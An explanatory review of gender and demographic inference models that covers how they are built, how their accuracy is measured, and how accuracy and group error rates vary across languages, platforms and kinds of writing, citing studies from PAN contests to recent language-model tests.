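# Gender bias and uneven accuracy in demographic inference models across languages and platforms

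## What do demographic inference models do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Demographic inference means guessing a person's gender, age, race or a similar trait from data that does not state it, such as their writing, name, online profile or photo. Researchers call the task author profiling when it uses only the person's writing. They have studied gender most, and nearly every model treats it as a choice between two categories, man and woman.

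A researcher might collect a million public posts about a new vaccine to find out whether men and women talk about it differently. The posts include account names and text, but few writers mention their gender, and asking them all is impractical. The researcher therefore uses a model to assign a gender to each account, then compares the two groups as if the assigned genders were facts. The comparison is only as reliable as those labels, and a model can label a large majority of accounts correctly while getting one group badly wrong.

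### How a model gets from data to a guess

*Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2009) sets out the standard procedure for inferring gender from text. It starts with documents whose authors' gender is known. A program converts each document into a list of feature frequencies, such as the number of times "the" occurs divided by the document's length. Some features concern style, such as parts of speech and function words (short grammatical words like "of" and "with"). Others concern content, for which the team kept the 1,000 words that best separated the groups. For each gender, a learning algorithm then gives every feature a weight, aiming to classify the known documents as accurately as possible. To classify a new document, the program multiplies each frequency by its weight for each gender, adds up the products and returns the gender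 with the higher total.

The team applied this to the complete posts of 19,320 English-language bloggers, half of them men, who had stated their gender. Determiners, prepositions and words such as "software" and "game" counted toward a male label, while pronouns such as "I" and "me" and words such as "mom" and "boyfriend" counted toward a female one. The classifier combined many of these weak tendencies and labeled 76.1% of the bloggers correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Content words alone were slightly more accurate than style alone (75.1% against 72.0%), but Argamon and colleagues warn that differences in subject matter may be specific to one collection. For example, a model that relies on men writing about software will do poorly on a site where everyone writes about software.

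Grammar sometimes reveals a writer's gender. In French, a man writes *je suis allé* ("I went") and a woman writes *je suis allée*. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, describes a French classifier that improved once it searched for such constructions.

Tools that infer gender from names use a simpler method. Genderize.io, for example, looks up a first name in a table that lists the proportion of women and men who bear it. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compare it with the "gender" package for the programming language R, whose table comes from US Social Security records. A lookup returns a probability, but researchers usually keep only a hard label, a single category such as "woman". *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) criticizes this practice, using the name Miaoran as an example. If a tool puts the name at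 60% female and the researcher counts every Miaoran as a woman, about four in ten are misclassified, always as women. Some newer tools replace the table with a neural network that processes the name letter by letter, so they can label names that were not in their training data.

Models usually use profile fields and photos together. M3, a neural network from 2019, takes an account's username, display name, self-description and profile photo, and returns a gender and an age bracket. Such a network learns its features from the raw letters and pixels during training, so nobody has to choose them. How much images add depends heavily on the model. PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018) was a contest in which teams predicted the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets and ten images per user. For English-language users, the winning team's accuracy was 79.7% from text, 81.6% from images and 85.8%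 from both. Two other teams' image models were within two percentage points of chance on the same images.

Large language models can infer demographics from a prompt without task-specific training, because they have already learned associations between names, wording and gender from their training text. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 263 US users of X (formerly Twitter). They prompted the model to reason step by step about the clues and then return a gender, an age group, a race and a confidence between 0 and 1, with "unknown" allowed where the evidence was thin. Gender accuracy was 94% with only the username and display name, stayed at 94% when they added a short bio, and rose to 95% with one tweet, 97% with three tweets and 98% with the profile photo. (They used an older model,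 GPT-4o, for the photo stage because GPT-5's interface did not yet accept images.) Nearly all of the gender signal was in the names, and in a sample this small, one percentage point is two or three people.

The wording of a prompt limits the answers a model can give. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes prompts that give a model only an X handle or profile link and ask for the user's gender, with "Female" and "Male" as the two permitted answers. The model must then label an unclear account as one or the other, and the researcher cannot tell it from the clear cases. Yang and colleagues' prompt lets the model leave such an account unlabelled.

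### Where the labels come from

To measure a model's accuracy, researchers compare its predictions with people's known traits. The best available check is a self-reported label, which is the trait as the person states it in a survey, an account form or a post. Nguyen and colleagues judge such information to be probably highly accurate but scarce. One study found ages for only 0.75% of Twitter users. People who state their gender or age may also differ from people who do not, so testing a model on the first group does not show how accurate it is on the second.

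When self-reports are missing, researchers infer the gender label from a biography. A coder checks a scholar's university page or a user's bio for pronouns, a photo or a title, and records a gender. Pipal and colleagues did this for 300 authors cited in political science journals. A second coder repeated the work for 75 of them and agreed with the first on 97.1% of the gender codes. That is good agreement, but it would not reveal errors where both coders made the same mistaken assumption about a photo.

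Annotators may also judge directly from the posts. In the online game behind *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, thousands of players guessed the gender and age of Twitter users from their tweets. Even the pooled guess of many players was wrong about gender for 16% of the users, which Nguyen and colleagues take as evidence that many people do not write in a gender-stereotyped way. Labels made from tweets alone would therefore contain errors, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce those errors.

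Judgements of this sort are perceived labels, which record a trait as other people see it from a name, a profile or a photo. They are the right target when the question is about perception, for instance whether employers treat applicants differently because of the gender a name suggests. For the vaccine researcher, who wants to know what women think, they are a substitute for people's actual gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* objects to studies that treat annotators' guesses as the truth without drawing this distinction. It also argues that nobody can put bounds on the error of a name-based method in a new setting without asking the people concerned. A good deal of published work would fail this strict standard, but the logic is hard to fault, since every other source of labels is itself a form of inference.

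The 94% to 98% accuracy that Yang and colleagues report depends heavily on how the team labeled accounts. Their annotators determined gender from pronouns in bios, first-name conventions and selfies. GPT-5 received the names and bios, and GPT-4o received the photos as well, so the models and annotators used much of the same evidence. The team also replaced users whose cues were ambiguous with users whose gender was easier to determine. The figure therefore measures agreement with human perception on easy accounts, and researchers working with unselected posts should expect lower accuracy.

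Researchers sometimes take the training labels from names, using a table like the ones above, instead of having people supply them. This is cheap and covers many accounts, but it mislabels anyone whose name is more common for another gender. It also drops everyone who uses a nickname or a rare name, so those people are missing from both the training and test data.

### Accuracy, baseline and error rate by group

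Accuracy is the share of people whom a model labels correctly. It is the figure most studies report first, and it can be misleading on its own. Suppose a model labels 1,000 people, 700 men and 300 women, with this result:

| | Labelled man | Labelled woman | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 men | 679 | 21 | 3% |
| 300 women | 69 | 231 | 23% |

The model misgenders 90 of 1,000 people, meaning it assigns them a gender that is not theirs, so its accuracy is 91%. Its error rate by group, the share of each group that it misgenders, is 3% for men and 23% for women. The 91% figure alone does not show this difference.

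Overall accuracy also depends on the proportions of men and women in the test set, because it is an average of the two groups' results, weighted by their size. If the two error rates stay the same, accuracy drops to 87% on a test set of 500 men and 500 women, and to 83% on one of 300 men and 700 women. A model that is better at recognising men scores higher when the test set has more men. Two studies may therefore report different accuracies for the same tool only because their samples had different proportions of men and women.

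An accuracy figure needs a baseline, which is the accuracy a program would reach by always guessing the most common group. In a sample of 700 men and 300 women, a program that always answers "man" is right 70% of the time but wrong about every woman. When groups are equally large, the baseline is 50% for two groups and lower for more, which makes raw accuracies for gender and age hard to compare. Of Yang and colleagues' 263 users, 146 were men, so the baseline for gender was about 56%, and GPT-5 reached 94% from names. The largest of their six age groups had 64 users, so the baseline for age was about 24%, and accuracy from names alone was 35%. Names were therefore much more useful for predicting gender than age.

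Comparing a model with a simple classifier is often more informative than comparing it with a constant guess. PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017) covered tweets in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, and its organisers ran a baseline classifier that counted the 1,000 most frequent words. The baseline averaged 67.6% accuracy for gender. The winning team averaged 82.5%, about 15 points above the baseline and 32 above chance.

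All of this assumes that the model labels everyone, but many tools do not. A name may be missing from the table, or a language model may answer "Unknown" or refuse. Pipal and colleagues therefore separate coverage, the share of people for whom a tool returns any label, from conditional accuracy, the share of those labels that are correct. Multiplying the two gives total accuracy, the chance that a person picked at random gets the right label.

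Their clearest example concerns race, but the arithmetic is the same for gender. They tested tools on about 18,000 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, had the highest conditional accuracy, 89.3%, but labelled only 50.5% of the voters, so its total accuracy was 45.1%. A specialised neural network called pyethnicity labelled every voter, 78.5% of them correctly. On the voters both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right slightly more often than Haiku, 90.0% of the time, so Haiku's higher conditional accuracy came from which voters it left unlabelled.

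Low coverage is not always a problem, but high coverage can be a model's main advantage. Of the 300 political science authors, Genderize.io labelled the gender of 229 with 97.4% accuracy, while Haiku, a language model, labelled 270 with 97.0% accuracy.

Contest tables also need careful reading. The PAN organisers averaged each team's results over the four languages and counted a skipped language as zero. One team that entered only Arabic correctly predicted the gender of 72.3% of the Arabic users, but its average in the 2017 gender ranking was 18.1%, far below what guessing would give.

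### From formal prose to Twitter

The field is about a quarter of a century old. Before it began, some scholars had maintained that men's and women's formal writing should not differ. Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002), in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, tested this on 566 books and other long documents from the British National Corpus, with men and women equally represented in each genre. Their program counted function words and sequences of parts of speech, and it identified the author's gender about 80% of the time. It did nearly as well with as few as sixteen features. Researchers next studied blogs, because bloggers often listed their gender and age, and then Twitter. PAN, a yearly series of contests in the analysis of texts and their authors, ran its first author profiling task in 2013, on the gender and age of people writing in English and Spanish. Later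 editions added languages and, in 2018, images. By 2020 the contest had moved on to other traits, such as whether a user spreads false news or hate speech. With language models, researchers can now get gender labels without assembling training data. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 in fees for roughly 40,000 names per model.

Most published uses are in research. Pipal and colleagues list studies of citation networks, hiring, legislatures and public office that infer race and gender from names. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, applied four name-based gender tools to the faculty it covered. Social media researchers use such tools to see which groups' opinions appear in a collection of posts. Outside research, PAN lists forensics, security and marketing as applications. An investigator may want a profile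 of whoever sent a harassing message, and a company may want to know what sort of people dislike its product.

### Differences by language, by platform and by group

A single accuracy figure describes how well a model performed on the people and texts in one test, and accuracy can change in several ways when the model is used on other people or texts.

The PAN contests compared accuracy across languages by letting teams train models on users of each language. The scores show how well a method works in Arabic, for example, when labelled Arabic tweets exist. Many languages lack labelled data, so the relevant test for them is cross-language transfer, which means training a model on some languages and testing it on another. The two tests can give very different results, so a claim that a tool "works in" a language means little unless the reader knows which test the developers ran.

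Accuracy also depends on the platform and the kind of writing. Argamon and colleagues split their bloggers into ten groups, trained a model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. This is an in-domain test, because the model is tested on new people but has been trained on thousands of similar blogs. In a cross-domain test, the model is tested on a different kind of text, and accuracy can drop severely. When Koppel and colleagues trained their program on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, or the reverse, accuracy fell to barely more than 50%. The vaccine researcher who downloads a model trained on blogs and runs it on short posts is also using it across domains, but has no labels to measure its accuracy.

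Differences between groups can exist inside one language and one platform, as with the 3% and 23% above. The groups may be men and women, or narrower ones such as women from one country or women over sixty. A small group can have a very high error rate with little effect on overall accuracy. A comparison across languages or platforms can also mix the three up. If the Arabic test set has a different share of women from the English one, or annotators labelled one set and users themselves labelled the other, part of the gap in accuracy comes from the test sets rather than the language.

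Tools that return only two genders misclassify every non-binary person, as *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* acknowledges for the non-binary faculty in its own data. If non-binary people make up 1% of a sample, these errors lower a model's overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

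## How much accuracy is lost in other languages?

A gender model can lose accuracy in another language for three reasons. Its developers may have trained it on one language and run it on another, so that most of what it learned no longer applies. They may have trained it on the right language but with too few labelled users. Or people who write in that language may leave fewer signs of their gender in the text. Studies often report one figure that combines all three losses, although they differ greatly in size. A word-based model loses nearly all of its advantage over chance when it is run on a language it wasn't trained on, whereas models trained separately for each language often do about as well in Portuguese or Turkish as in English.

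### Running a model on a language outside its training data

*Bleaching Text* (van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues, 2018) measures this loss most directly. The researchers used 200 tweets each from Twitter users who wrote in English, Dutch, French, Portuguese or Spanish, with gender labels assigned by annotators. They dropped users from the larger group until there were equal numbers of men and women, so the baseline accuracy is 50%. Their word-based model used the same features as the winning entry in PAN's 2017 contest: single words, pairs of words, and sequences of three to six characters.

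When they trained and tested this model on the same language, its accuracy averaged 80.5%. The average fell to 53.7% when they trained on one language and tested on another, and to 56.3% when they trained on four languages and tested on the fifth.

| Test language | Users | Word-based, same language | Word-based, trained on the other four | Bleached, trained on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
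| English | 850 | 69.3% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Dutch | 894 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| French | 1,008 | 80.8% | 53.8% | 65.4% |
| Portuguese | 3,066 | 86.0% | 63.8% | 58.9% |
| Spanish | 8,112 | 85.3% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Average | | 80.5% | 56.3% | 63.9% |

The word-based model fails in other languages because its weights are tied to specific strings of letters. A weight that counts "boyfriend" toward a female label is useless on a Dutch tweet, as is almost everything else the model learned. The model does somewhat better between related languages, which share words and word parts. A model trained on Portuguese correctly labelled 64.8% of Spanish users, and one trained on Spanish correctly labelled 61.2% of Portuguese users. Models trained on English scored between 48.0% (on French) and 52.8% (on Dutch), about the same as random guessing.

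The team's remedy, which they call bleaching, replaces each word with codes that describe its form and then trains the model on the codes. They illustrate it with the tweet "a bag of Doritos for lunch!", which ends in a few emojis:

| | a | bag | of | Doritos | for | lunch! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Length | 01 | 03 | 02 | 07 | 03 | 06 |
| Punctuation kept | W | W | W | W | W | W! |
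| Punctuation grouped | W | W | W | W | W | WP |
| Shape | L | LL | LL | ULL | LL | LLX |
| Vowels | V | CVC | VC | CVCVCVC | CVC | CVCCCO |

The frequency code records how common a word is in the training tweets, on a scale where each step is roughly a factor of ten. The length code counts characters, with a leading zero to distinguish it from a frequency. In the next row, any run of letters or digits becomes W and punctuation stays as it is. The row below also replaces punctuation with classes: P for ordinary marks, E for a smiley typed with punctuation and J for an emoji. The shape code uses U for a capital, L for a lower-case letter, D for a digit and X for anything else, and cuts repeats to two. The last row marks vowels as V, other letters as C and remaining characters as O.

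The classifier then uses sequences of five codes as it would use sequences of words. Among the sequences that best separated the groups in all five languages, those with emojis indicated women, and those with quotation marks or question marks indicated men. A model can learn this from Spanish users and apply it to Dutch ones because the codes look the same in both languages.

Bleaching throws away useful information, and it lowered average accuracy from 80.5% to about 69% when models were trained and tested in the same language. When models were tested on a language they had not been trained on, it raised the average from 56.3% to 63.9%. A bleached model trained on other languages therefore beats the 50% baseline by a little under half as much as a word-based model does in its own language. For Portuguese, the word-based model transferred better than the bleached one (63.8% against 58.9%),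 probably because its training data included thousands of Spanish users. For Spanish, a third method, multilingual embeddings, transferred best, with 71.3% accuracy. This method represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings in different languages get similar lists. However, its accuracy was at chance for French, and building the lists required between 30 million and 1.5 billion tweets per language.

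All five languages are European and use the Latin alphabet. The researchers expect the vowel and shape codes to be meaningless in distant languages. Arabic and Hindi, for instance, have no capital letters. The 63.9% is probably an optimistic estimate for distant languages.

They also tested whether people can guess gender in a language they do not know. Dutch speakers who knew no Portuguese read 20 tweets from each of 200 Portuguese-language users and guessed the gender correctly 58.7% of the time. French speakers reading Dutch were right 60.3% of the time, and Dutch speakers reading Dutch 70.5%. On the same tweets, the bleached model scored 57.0% for Portuguese and 50.5% for Dutch. With 200 tweets per user, it reached 61.5% and 62.0%. Gender can therefore be predicted to some extent without knowing the vocabulary, but people reading an unfamiliar language, and the model given 200 tweets,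 still mislabel about four users in ten.

A year earlier, Ljubešić, Fišer and Erjavec (2017), in *Language-independent Gender Prediction on Twitter*, had ignored the words altogether. They described each user by 51 features that mean the same thing in any language, such as the share of tweets with an emoji or a link, usual posting hour, number of followers and profile background colour. Their data covered 16,156 users tweeting in German, Italian, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish. For comparison, they trained an ordinary text model on sequences of five characters.

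They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of people labelled as women who are women) and recall (the share of women the model finds). They also computed F1 for men and averaged the two scores, weighted by group size. Always guessing the most common group scored only 35 to 51 out of 100. Averaged over the six languages, the text model scored 78 within a language and 58 across languages, a loss of about 20 points. The 51-feature models scored lower within a language, at 68, but fell only to 64 across languages.

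The models lose little accuracy because men and women differed in similar ways in all six languages. Women used more emojis everywhere, and men posted more links and more smileys typed with punctuation. Other habits varied by language. Retweets made up a larger share of men's tweets in German and Dutch, and a larger share of women's in the other four languages. When the team grouped the languages by the size of these gender differences, Portuguese and Spanish were the most similar, French and Italian joined them next, and German and Dutch formed a separate pair. The team attributes the pattern mainly to culture, since only four of the 51 features relate to language.

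These two studies are not independent, because both draw on TwiSty, a collection of Twitter users who had posted the results of a personality test. Such people may not write like everyone else. TwiSty's gender labels also reflect perceived gender, which annotators judged from names, descriptions and photos.

Training on all the languages at once is easier than transfer to a new language, but researchers sometimes present the two as the same thing. Soler-Company and Wanner (2015), in *Multiple Language Gender Identification for Blog Posts*, merged 29,117 newspaper blog posts in English, Spanish, French, German, Italian and Catalan. A single model with 27 features, such as punctuation and word length, identified the author's gender for 77.0% of the posts. Separate models for each language, with more features, scored between 77% (German) and 88% (Spanish and Catalan), with English at 80%. Every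 language was in the training data, so the 77.0% doesn't measure accuracy on a new one. The collection also had few authors: 18 people wrote all 4,310 French posts. Posts by one person probably fell into both the training and the test data, which would let the model score well by recognising individual writers.

### Separate models for each language

The transfer results do not necessarily mean that other languages are harder to work with than English. In the study by van der Goot and colleagues, English had the lowest accuracy of the five languages when each had its own model, at 69.3% against 86.0% for Portuguese and 85.3% for Spanish. The researchers suggest that the small English sample may be the reason, which is plausible because it had 850 users against 8,112 for Spanish. But sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because Dutch had only 44 more users than English and reached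 81.3%. The English users also came from an older collection than the rest, so they may have differed in other ways.

PAN's 2017 contest, which gave every team the same data, offers a fairer comparison. The winning team labelled 84.5% of the Portuguese-language users correctly, 83.2% of the Spanish, 82.3% of the English and 80.1% of the Arabic. The best and worst languages differ by about four points, and English falls between them.

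Accuracy varies more in languages further from English. In *Gender Inference of Twitter Users in Non-English Contexts*, Ciot, Sonderegger and Ruths (2013) trained the same standard classifier separately on users tweeting in each of four languages. It was 87% accurate for Turkish, 83% for Indonesian, 76% for French and 63% for Japanese. Earlier work on English had mostly reported 80% to 85%.

Turkish and Indonesian have no grammatical gender or separate words for "he" and "she", so the classifier must have used other signs. Turkish men used familiar forms of address for other men and swore more. Indonesian men used slang for "you" and the English "bro", while women preferred politer pronouns. Football words also counted toward a male label in both languages, so the model might only have been detecting football fans, but accuracy barely changed when the team removed those words.

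Ciot and colleagues attribute the poor Japanese result to the writing system, which has thousands of characters and no spaces between words. Software that split the text into words did not help. Still, the classifier found signs of gender in Japanese, including *boku*, an informal "I" that men use, and polite verb endings, which were more common among women.

Sample size may also explain the differences in accuracy, though Ciot and colleagues do not discuss it. They balanced each set by dropping users from the larger group, which left at most 618 Japanese users, 874 French, 1,954 Indonesian and 3,344 Turkish. Accuracy rose with sample size across the four languages. With so few languages this could be a coincidence, but the study's design does not separate the effect of language from that of sample size. The study also included only users whose profile photos at least four of five online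 workers had judged to show the same gender, which probably removed difficult cases in every language. Japanese names are not an obstacle in themselves, since the language model GPT-4o mini averaged 93.7% on lists of them in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025).

### Grammatical gender as a signal

French adjectives and participles change with the writer's gender, as in *je suis allé* and *je suis allée*, and Ciot and colleagues built a second French classifier that used this pattern. It searched each user's tweets for *je suis* ("I am") and its many abbreviations, such as *jsuis*, and looked up the gender of the adjective or participle that followed. It labeled users who wrote feminine forms as female and everyone else who used the construction as male.

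The program found such phrases in the tweets of 723 of the 943 French users and labelled 90% of them correctly. It passed the other 220 users to the standard classifier, which got only 62% right. Together the two methods reached 83% accuracy, up from 76%. The way people write online weakens the grammar rule. Women often left off the feminine ending, which usually adds a letter and doesn't change the sound of words like *allée*, whereas most men used the masculine form.

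Slavic languages mark gender more often. In Slovene, "I worked" is *sem delal* for a man and *sem delala* for a woman, and the same endings appear whenever writers use the past, future or conditional about themselves. In *Gender Profiling for Slovene Twitter Communication*, Verhoeven, Škrjanec and Pollak (2017) trained a classifier on the tweets of 3,490 Slovene users, 68.5% of them men, and it labelled 92.6% correctly. When they reduced every word to its dictionary form, which removes the gendered endings, and trained again, accuracy fell to 87.9%.

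So the gendered endings added about five points, and most of the signal came from what people wrote about and how they wrote. Mentions of beer, cars and football counted toward a male label, while tea, chocolate and relatives counted toward a female one. Typed smileys also mostly counted toward a female label, although Ljubešić and colleagues had found them more common among men in all six of their languages. A feature that exists in every language can therefore be associated with men in one study and women in another. The 92.6% is also somewhat circular, because annotators had checked the gendered endings in the few cases where a user's name, photo and description left them unsure.

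Speeches in parliament give the best comparison across languages, because the speakers' gender is on record and the setting is similar. Miok, Hidalgo-Tenorio and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-aspect Multilingual and Cross-lingual Parliamentary Speech Analysis*, drew 2,500 speeches by men and 2,500 by women from each of six parliaments. For each country, they trained a separate copy of mBERT, a neural network already trained on text in 104 languages. They then machine-translated the speeches into English, which hides the gendered endings, and repeated the experiment.

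| Parliament | Original language | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 88% | 77% |
| Czech Republic | 86% | 65% |
| Bulgaria | 70% | 73% |
| Spain | 66% | 66% |
| France | 58% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 58% | – |

The Czech model lost 21 points after translation and the Slovene model lost 11, so both had relied heavily on the endings. Translation made no difference for Spanish or French, and the three-point rise for Bulgarian is about what chance could produce in a test set of 1,000 speeches. French and Spanish adjectives change with the speaker's gender, but members of parliament evidently use them about themselves too rarely to help a model. Miok and colleagues suggest that the formal and uniform style of French politics makes the speakers harder to tell apart. Some of the Slovene model's remaining 77% may come from recognising individual women, because the team divided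 speeches, not speakers, into training and test sets, and women gave few of the Slovene speeches.

Translating foreign-language posts into English before analysing them is a common shortcut, and the Czech figures show one of its costs.

Dutch, like English, rarely shows the speaker's gender in its grammar. Vanmassenhove, Moryossef and colleagues (2019) note in *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* that Russian and Italian verbs, adjectives and nouns can all reflect the speaker's gender, while in Dutch this is mostly limited to nouns like *acteur* and *actrice*. Their system won a contest on Dutch texts with an average accuracy of only 64.9%, even when the training and test texts came from the same kind of source. The lack of grammatical cues is not the main reason for the low score, because the Dutch model of van der Goot and colleagues reached 81.3% without such cues. That model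 had 200 tweets per person. When it had only 20, its accuracy on a sample of 200 users fell from 81.0% to 69.0%. The amount of text per person seems to matter at least as much as the grammar of the language.

Italian supports this reading. It marks the speaker's gender regularly, yet according to *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Cross-Genre Gender Prediction (GxG) Task*, none of the 50 entries in a contest on Italian texts passed 70% accuracy. The texts ranged from tweets and YouTube comments to children's essays and journalism, and a reporter who never writes in the first person leaves no such marks. In Russian, grammatical cues did contribute to a winning entry. Markov, Gómez-Adorno and colleagues (2017) combined them with words, character sequences and word endings in most of their systems and achieved the highest overall accuracy, as reported in *The Winning Approach to Cross-Genre Gender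 Identification in Russian at RUSProfiling 2017*.

### When a language has few labelled users

A separate model for each language needs labelled users, which most languages lack. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) presents M3, a network intended to get around this problem. M3 infers gender and age from an account's names, description and photo, and was built for 32 languages commonly spoken in Europe. The researchers started from about four million Twitter accounts whose descriptions revealed the owner's gender in phrases such as "mother of two wonderful kids". They could write reliable search patterns for such phrases in only five languages (English, Spanish, French, German and Swedish), and most of the accounts were in English. During training they hid the revealing word so the network had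 to learn from the rest of the profile.

They then enlarged the training data with two techniques. One, co-training, uses the two sources of evidence in each account, a photo and text. The team first trained a network on photos alone, reasoning that pictures express gender more uniformly across cultures than words do. They ran it on 37 million unlabelled accounts in the 32 languages and kept the gender labels in which it was at least 90% confident. They used those labels to train the text network on the same accounts' text, then used the text network to label more accounts. This allowed them to train on descriptions in languages such as Slovenian without anyone having to read them.

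The second technique translated labelled descriptions word by word using bilingual dictionaries, and discarded any description in which it could translate fewer than 80% of the words. This method usually produces bad sentences, but a profile description is often just a list of nouns ("teacher, runner, dog owner"), so the result was often good enough. After both steps the team had 14.5 million gender labels. The network also processes text letter by letter, with a marker for the language, so it can apply what it learns about spellings in one language to similar spellings in another.

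To test M3 beyond English, the team paid workers to judge up to 200 accounts in each language and kept the 4,732 accounts on which at least two of three workers agreed. Co-training and translation raised the model's gender F1 from 0.875 to 0.915, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its F1 for age, in four brackets, from 0.325 to 0.425. On the mostly English accounts, where labels were less scarce, gender F1 was 0.918 with or without the two techniques.

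These scores suggest that M3 is as accurate in 32 languages as in English, but the two test sets were labeled differently. The labels in the English-dominated set came from what people had stated about themselves. The multilingual labels record how workers perceived the account holders. They have the same weakness as those of Yang and colleagues, because the workers judged from the evidence that M3 receives and the set excludes accounts on which they could not agree. When the team gave M3 only photos, it did better on the multilingual set (0.837) than on the mostly English one (0.743), as one would expect if the workers had relied on the photos too. Real accuracy on Bosnian or Welsh accounts is probably lower than the score of 0.915 suggests, but this test cannot show by how much.

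Gender scores were similar for most of the 32 languages. Age scores ranged from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh, but some of this spread is noise, since each language had only about 150 accounts on average. The workers also agreed much less about age than about gender. Because M3 does not read posts, its results cannot show how well a text-based model would work in these languages.

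For posts, the nearest recent evidence comes from a related task, deciding which texts have the same author. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) compared versions of the same language models trained on English alone or on many languages. It measured how often a search for texts by the same writer succeeded within the first eight results. For Meta's Llama 3.2, multilingual training raised this rate from 51.0% to 58.5% for French, from 43.1% to 55.5% for Farsi and from 18.2% to 40.6% for Hebrew. Training data in the target language therefore still mattered, even for a large model that had already processed many languages.

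No single model was best in every language in *AuthBench* (2026), a test of authorship models on ten languages. One model led in Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian, others led in Chinese, English, German and Hindi, and a simple method that counts words was narrowly best in Arabic. The leading multilingual model scored between 0.190 and 0.422, depending on the language. Gender models could vary in the same way, so the one with the best average over many languages may be a poor choice for a particular language.

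### South Asian and African languages

Outside Europe and a few large languages, there is very little evidence on gender. In *Celebrity Profiling on Short Urdu Text using Twitter Followers' Feed*, Hamza, Jafar and Sharjeel (2025) built what they describe as the first collection of its kind for Urdu. They tried to predict the gender of 100 celebrities from the tweets of ten followers each, on the theory that fans resemble the people they follow, and report a score of 0.65. With so few celebrities, a handful of different guesses would change that score noticeably. The score also doesn't measure author profiling, because the program never reads the celebrity's own writing. Urdu verbs mark gender, but here their endings reveal the gender of the followers, and the celebrity's gender still has to be guessed.

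Hindi verbs also mark gender, but Bengali verbs and pronouns do not. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) explains that readers of Bengali often infer a person's gender from names and words for relatives, which can also reveal whether the person comes from a Hindu or a Muslim community. The Slovene and Czech results suggest that inferring gender would be easier in Hindi or Urdu than in Bengali, but there are no labelled posts to test this. Developers also cannot simply reuse a Hindi model for Bengali, which lacks the gendered verb endings that help in Hindi.

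Labelled data is even scarcer for African languages. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), a survey of language technology for the continent, cites a classification that puts most African languages in groups with little or no labelled data of any kind. There seem to be no published tests of gender inference from text in languages such as Wolof or Yoruba, so how much accuracy is lost there is unknown. The transfer experiments make it unwise to assume that a model trained on English or French would do much better than chance on these languages.

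Errors can begin before a gender model runs, because researchers usually sort posts by language first to choose the right model. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT identified widely used languages well but often misidentified African ones, including Wolof, or refused to answer. Specialised tools cover far more languages, with AfroLID identifying 517 African languages and varieties and GlotLID-M identifying 1,665 languages worldwide. But people who write in African languages often mix them with others in the same message, which makes identification harder. If the software mistakes a Wolof post for French, the post goes to a French model that searches for *je suis*. If the software cannot identify the language at all, the study omits the writer.

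## How much accuracy is lost on other platforms and kinds of writing?

A gender model can also fail in the language it was trained on when the text comes from a different platform or is a different kind of writing. In published tests of this, accuracy has mostly been between 50%, which is chance, and 65%. The change in platform or kind of writing does not explain all of the low accuracy, because some kinds of writing are hard to classify even for models trained on them. Models trained on other kinds of text score between 0 and almost 20 percentage points lower than models trained on the kind being tested.

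### Blogs and online conversations

Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, trained models on each of two long-used collections of English text and tested them on the other. PAN13 holds online conversations from PAN's first author profiling contest, and the second collection holds the 2004 blogs that Argamon and colleagues had used. In both, people had stated their own gender and age. The team joined each person's posts into a single text, deleted links and balanced the numbers of men and women, so the baseline for gender is 50%. They also removed adults who had posed as minors in the conversations.

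Chen and colleagues trained seven classifiers on each collection. Four work from word frequencies, and the best known, logistic regression, gives each word a weight much as Argamon and colleagues' program did. The other three (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) are neural networks that had already processed large amounts of English before they were trained further on the gender labels. The table gives each classifier's gender accuracy, averaged over six runs.

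| Classifier | Blogs, trained on blogs | Blogs, trained on conversations | Conversations, trained on conversations | Conversations, trained on blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76% | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| Decision tree | 63% | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| Random forest | 65% | 50% | 58% | 51% |
| Naive Bayes | 61% | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| BERT | 76% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 79% | 69% | 64% | 55% |
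| XLNet | 77% | 68% | 60% | 55% |

RoBERTa was the most accurate model in every column. It lost about ten points in each direction, but the loss was more serious on conversations. Its lead over chance there fell from 14 points to 5, leaving it right only 55% of the time, which is close to useless. On blogs, its lead fell from 29 points to 19.

Logistic regression came within three points of RoBERTa on blogs when both had trained on blogs, but it was 12 points behind after training on conversations. Comparing the two only in-domain would make them look nearly interchangeable. Chen and colleagues recommend the simpler classifiers anyway, because anyone can inspect the weights and see which words a label depends on. That is a real advantage, but in their own results the simpler classifiers seem to be much less accurate on new text.

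Models trained on conversations transferred to blogs much better than models trained on blogs transferred to conversations. The conversation training set had 75,898 people, compared with 4,190 for the blogs, and a model trained on more people depends less on the habits of a few. The blog test set also had about 7,000 words per person, compared with about 500 for the conversations.

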